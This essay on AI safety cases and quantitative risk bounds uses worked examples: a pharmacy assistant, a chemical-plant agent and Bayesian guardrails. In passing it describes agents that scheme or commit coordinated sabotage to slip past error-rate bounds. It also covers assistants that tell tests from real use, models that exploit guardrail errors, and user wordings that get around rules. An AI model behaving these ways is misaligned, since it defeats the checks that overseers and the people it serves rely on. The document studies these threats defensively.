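To conclude that an assistant is safe to use, a developer has to combine several bounds and defend the assumptions behind each. Engineers call the resulting argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry and healthcare now also use them.

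According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to writing similar documents.

### Probabilities in published safety cases

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Harm is unacceptable if it costs more than $10 million, kills anyone or causes more than one casualty. The draft divides this allowance among three causes:

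- 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice
- 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes
- 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal that the company didn't intend

These figures add up to 1 in 10,000, so the main claim follows if every possible harm has one of these causes and each limit holds. The allowance for scheming also helps determine what share of sabotaged code the company's checks must catch. But the figures are targets, not measurements. One open objection listed in the draft is that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure or assessed how confident a reader should be in it. RobotCorp also has yet to gather most of its evidence, so the draft supports funding more work, not deploying the agent.

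RobotCorp first tried to build on a safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its model can't scheme well enough to cause severe harm. That argument covers use inside Google under Google's oversight, but a customer gets the model without that oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also found new concerns that affect the scope of the argument. The pharmacy would have the same difficulty if it relied on its provider's safety case.

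The sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies more heavily on a bound on an error rate. It concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might commit sabotage. They hope that training can keep the share of bad actions below some ε, and they argue that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions. Suppose ε is 0.1%, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in ten million. But an agent that coordinated its errors could take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the rest. Its error rate would still be 0.1%, and its sabotage would succeed in 10% of runs.

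If a single bad action can cause unacceptable harm, the bound gives no protection, because the agent may take one in every run. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to low-stakes uses, where a few errors can't cause such harm. They also acknowledge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

The reader of a safety case also needs to know how far to trust the argument around the numbers. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks. All seven parts must hold, so 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They expect such confidence to be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future. They still find the exercise useful because it shows which doubts matter most and can help a developer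 decide when to stop. Standards for cars and aircraft software set how much rigour a given risk requires, but no such standard exists for frontier AI.

Feakins and colleagues object more generally to safety cases that rely on testing a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

### A claim for the pharmacy assistant

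The claim below covers only conversations in which a customer asks for a child's dose. These are about 1% of all conversations, so an assistant that never obeyed the rule would still satisfy a 2.6% limit on violations across all conversations.

| Line of the claim | What the pharmacy states | Adds to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No reply states a dose for anyone under 18, in any wording | – |
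| Population | Conversations in which a customer asks for a child's dose, in the six months after launch | – |
| Tolerated rate | 3% of these conversations, fixed before the test | – |
| Test sample | 3,000 independent conversations, none of which the judge flags | 0.1% |
| Judge's error | The judge misses a violation in at most 0.5% of conversations | 0.5% |
| Shift allowance | The total variation distance between the test and use is at most 2% | 2% |
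| Limit on the violation rate in use | | 2.6% |

The earlier inequalities for judge errors and shift let us add the three percentages, for a total of 2.6%. If 10,000 of a million customers ask for a child's dose, up to 260 of them could get one.

The claim succeeds if the tolerated rate is 3%, but the same evidence would leave it open if the rate were 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, labels such a claim "unresolved" and says that this doesn't mean safe. It also requires the developer to fix the tolerated rate before the test. Otherwise, a pharmacy that got 2.6% could choose 3% afterward to make its claim succeed.

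The limit isn't certain. If the figures for the test and the judge each have 95% confidence, the two together have at least 90%. The shift allowance is only a judgement, and if the pharmacy is only 80% sure that the distance stays below 2%, its confidence in the whole claim may be as low as 70%.

Several events would void the claim:

- The provider changes the model.
- The pharmacy changes the system message, the decoding settings, a filter or the documents that the assistant can read.
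- Customers start to share a wording that gets around the rule, and the distance grows beyond 2%.
- The assistant can tell test conversations from real ones, which also increases the distance.
- The pharmacy reuses the test conversations to improve the system message.

RobotCorp's draft restricts the agent to proposing code after any update to the model, its software or its permissions, until the company has repeated its checks. The pharmacy could likewise have a pharmacist approve every reply after an update until the assistant has passed a new test.

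The shift allowance is more than three-quarters of the total, so reducing it helps most:

| Change | New limit |
|---|---|
| Run ten times as many tests | 2.51% |
| Have a pharmacist read all 3,000 conversations, with no judge errors to allow for | 2.1% |
| Reduce the distance from 2% to 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Have a pharmacist read them and reduce the distance | 0.3% |

The pharmacy could reduce the distance by testing on recent conversations with real customers and repeating the test every month. It could also replace free text with a form that asks for the medicine and the patient's age, and send anything that doesn't fit the form to a pharmacist.

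The judge's error may also make the large test pointless. A pharmacist could certify the judge's 0.5% error rate by checking it on about 600 of the assistant's conversations and finding no mistakes. If the judge had flagged none of them, those 600 conversations would contain no violations, which is enough to bound the violation rate at 0.5%. That is tighter than the 0.6% bound from combining the judge with 3,000 tests. The judge would be more useful if the pharmacist certified the share of violations it misses.

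### One catastrophe in a billion uses

Suppose an AI agent controls the valves at a chemical plant, and its operator will tolerate a catastrophic action at most once in a billion uses. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a billion uses is still 63%.

By the zero-failure formula, testing alone would take

ln(20) / 0.000000001 ≈ 3 billion

trials without a violation, at 95% confidence. A company with enough computers could run that many in simulation. At one minute per trial, a million copies of the agent would finish in about two days.

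The rest of the claim is much harder to support. With the pharmacy's allowances of 0.5% for the judge and 2% for shift, 3 billion clean trials would give a limit of 2.5000001%, which is 25 million times the tolerated rate. An explosion is easier to recognise than a paraphrased dose, so the judge's error might be close to zero. But the distance between the simulation and the plant would have to be below one in a billion, and no simulation is known to be that accurate. Splitting the tolerated rate equally among the three allowances would also raise the number of trials needed to 9 billion.

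Testing at the plant would remove the difference between simulation and reality, but it would take far too long and could cause the accident. Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. *CUBICS* (2026) says it is infeasible to show safety by mileage alone, and notes that failure rates can depend on driving conditions, so a single average may be misleading.

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining several barriers. Suppose a catastrophe requires the agent to choose the wrong valve, a monitoring program to miss the error, and a mechanical lock to fail. If these failures are independent and each happens at most once in a thousand uses, all three happen together at most once in a billion. Testing each barrier to that one-in-a-thousand level takes 3,000 trials without a failure, or 9,000 in total.

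But the safety claim now depends on the three barriers failing independently. If one situation in a million defeats all three at once, the catastrophe rate is a thousand times the tolerated rate, and 9,000 trials would almost certainly miss it. Ruling out such a situation by testing would take 3 billion trials again. RobotCorp's draft has the same gap. Its argument about checking code needs four safeguards that don't share a cause of failure, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues rate the lack of evidence for this as a severe open problem. Physical limits that the agent's code can't override would partly help, because a software error is less likely to defeat them too.

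### Weighing theories about the world

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose to estimate the risk of each action just before an AI takes it. A separate system, the guardrail, keeps a list of theories about how the world works and uses Bayes' rule to update each theory's weight from its prior value as data come in. Each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if a cautious estimate based on these probabilities is too high.

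Suppose the pharmacy also sells medicines for dogs, and a customer writes: "She's 14 kg, the bottle says 5 ml, is that ok?" The assistant is about to say yes, which would confirm a child's dose if "she" is a child. The guardrail considers three theories, with weights based on earlier customers:

| Customers who write such messages mean | Weight | Chance that "yes" confirms a child's dose |
|---|---|---|
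| Always a dog | 90% | 0% |
| A dog half the time and a child half the time | 9% | 50% |
| Always a child | 1% | 100% |

The weighted average is 5.5%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends averaging this way because a system that relies on a single explanation can be overconfident. But if the last theory is true, the real risk is 100%, and the average understates it.

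Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and those ranked above it. With α = 5%, the guardrail keeps the first two theories, since the second theory's share is 9/99, or about 9%, and the limit on the risk is 50%. With α = 0.5%, it keeps all three and the limit is 100%.

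Their theorem requires

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm from any action then never exceeds the highest chance given by any theory the guardrail has kept. This is because data from the true theory rarely lower its weight by much. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, so the guardrail always keeps it.

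The bound doesn't require independent data, and it covers every situation that the theories describe. A safety claim based on it would therefore not need a separate allowance for shift, which was by far the largest item in the pharmacy's claim.

In exchange, the true theory has to be on the list from the start. If its prior weight is zero, no positive α meets the condition and the theorem gives no guarantee. If its prior weight is one in a million, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00000005, so a theory with hardly any weight could block an action. With a long list of theories, at least one will probably predict harm from almost anything the assistant might say.

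If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weights can concentrate on the theories closest to it in KL divergence. As with the latent tasks of Wies and colleagues, a theory can be very close by this measure and still be wrong about the rare cases that matter. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will work with partial theories, which wouldn't have to describe the whole world correctly.

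The data may also fail to distinguish between two theories. Suppose that under one theory a violation is stating a dose, and under the other it is whatever the judge flags. As long as the judge makes no mistakes, both theories predict the same records, so their relative weights stay the same. The guardrail can keep both and be cautious about any action that might deceive the judge. After the judge's first mistake, however, the records favour the second theory, which is wrong.

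Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten actions, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first, and the true rule was always among them. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. Even a guardrail that knew the true rule allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. If each action has a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%, so the risk limit for each action has to be much stricter than the limit for a whole conversation.

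The list of theories in the game was short enough to check completely. A guardrail for a language model would have to estimate the weights with another neural network, whose errors the theorem doesn't cover. The AI that proposes the actions might also learn to exploit those errors.

A later proposal makes a different claim. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an AI trained only to estimate probabilities, with no reward for the effects of its predictions. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, one that would add too much risk of harm even behind a guardrail. They prove that

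chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors with similar training loss that are dangerous before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is a few lines long, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training favours those errors. Testers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar loss, but the paper concedes that confirming a small value is harder. The paper also measures danger by what an ideal Bayesian would predict from the available data, rather than by what is true. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a predictor that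 misses it can still count as safe.

### The debate over proof-like guarantees

These proposals belong to a wider programme called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research area but notes that good world models remain hard to build.

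The main argument for the programme is that a test that finds no failures can't rule out failures on inputs unlike those tested, while a proof can cover every input the world model allows. The world model can leave out irrelevant details and overstate dangers, as long as it includes every danger.

Critics reply that this only moves the problem. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker points out that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world, and would rather researchers spent the time identifying specific threats. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the programme with the models engineers use to calculate stresses in bridges, and argues that the programme is meant to prove far more than those models can. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations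 for AI Safety*, argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental as well as practical limits.

Defenders answer part of this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* claims that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it would solve every problem. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one defender argues that developers can design systems that are easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary software. The same commenter adds that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life. The point about design is stronger, because the laws of physics don't help the pharmacy work out whether "she" refers to a child or a dog.

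The pharmacy could design its assistant for verification by letting the model choose only from 200 replies that a pharmacist has approved. If no reply can state or confirm a child's dose, the violation rate is zero for every prompt, even a hostile one, and the pharmacy needs no bound on the model. To check this, the pharmacist has to consider what each reply could mean after any possible question, which requires a small world model. For example, if "Yes, that's right" is on the list, a parent can ask whether 5 ml is correct for a six-year-old and get a dose confirmed. A careful person can probably check 200 short replies this way. But the assistant could not then answer many of the harmless questions the pharmacy wanted a language model for.
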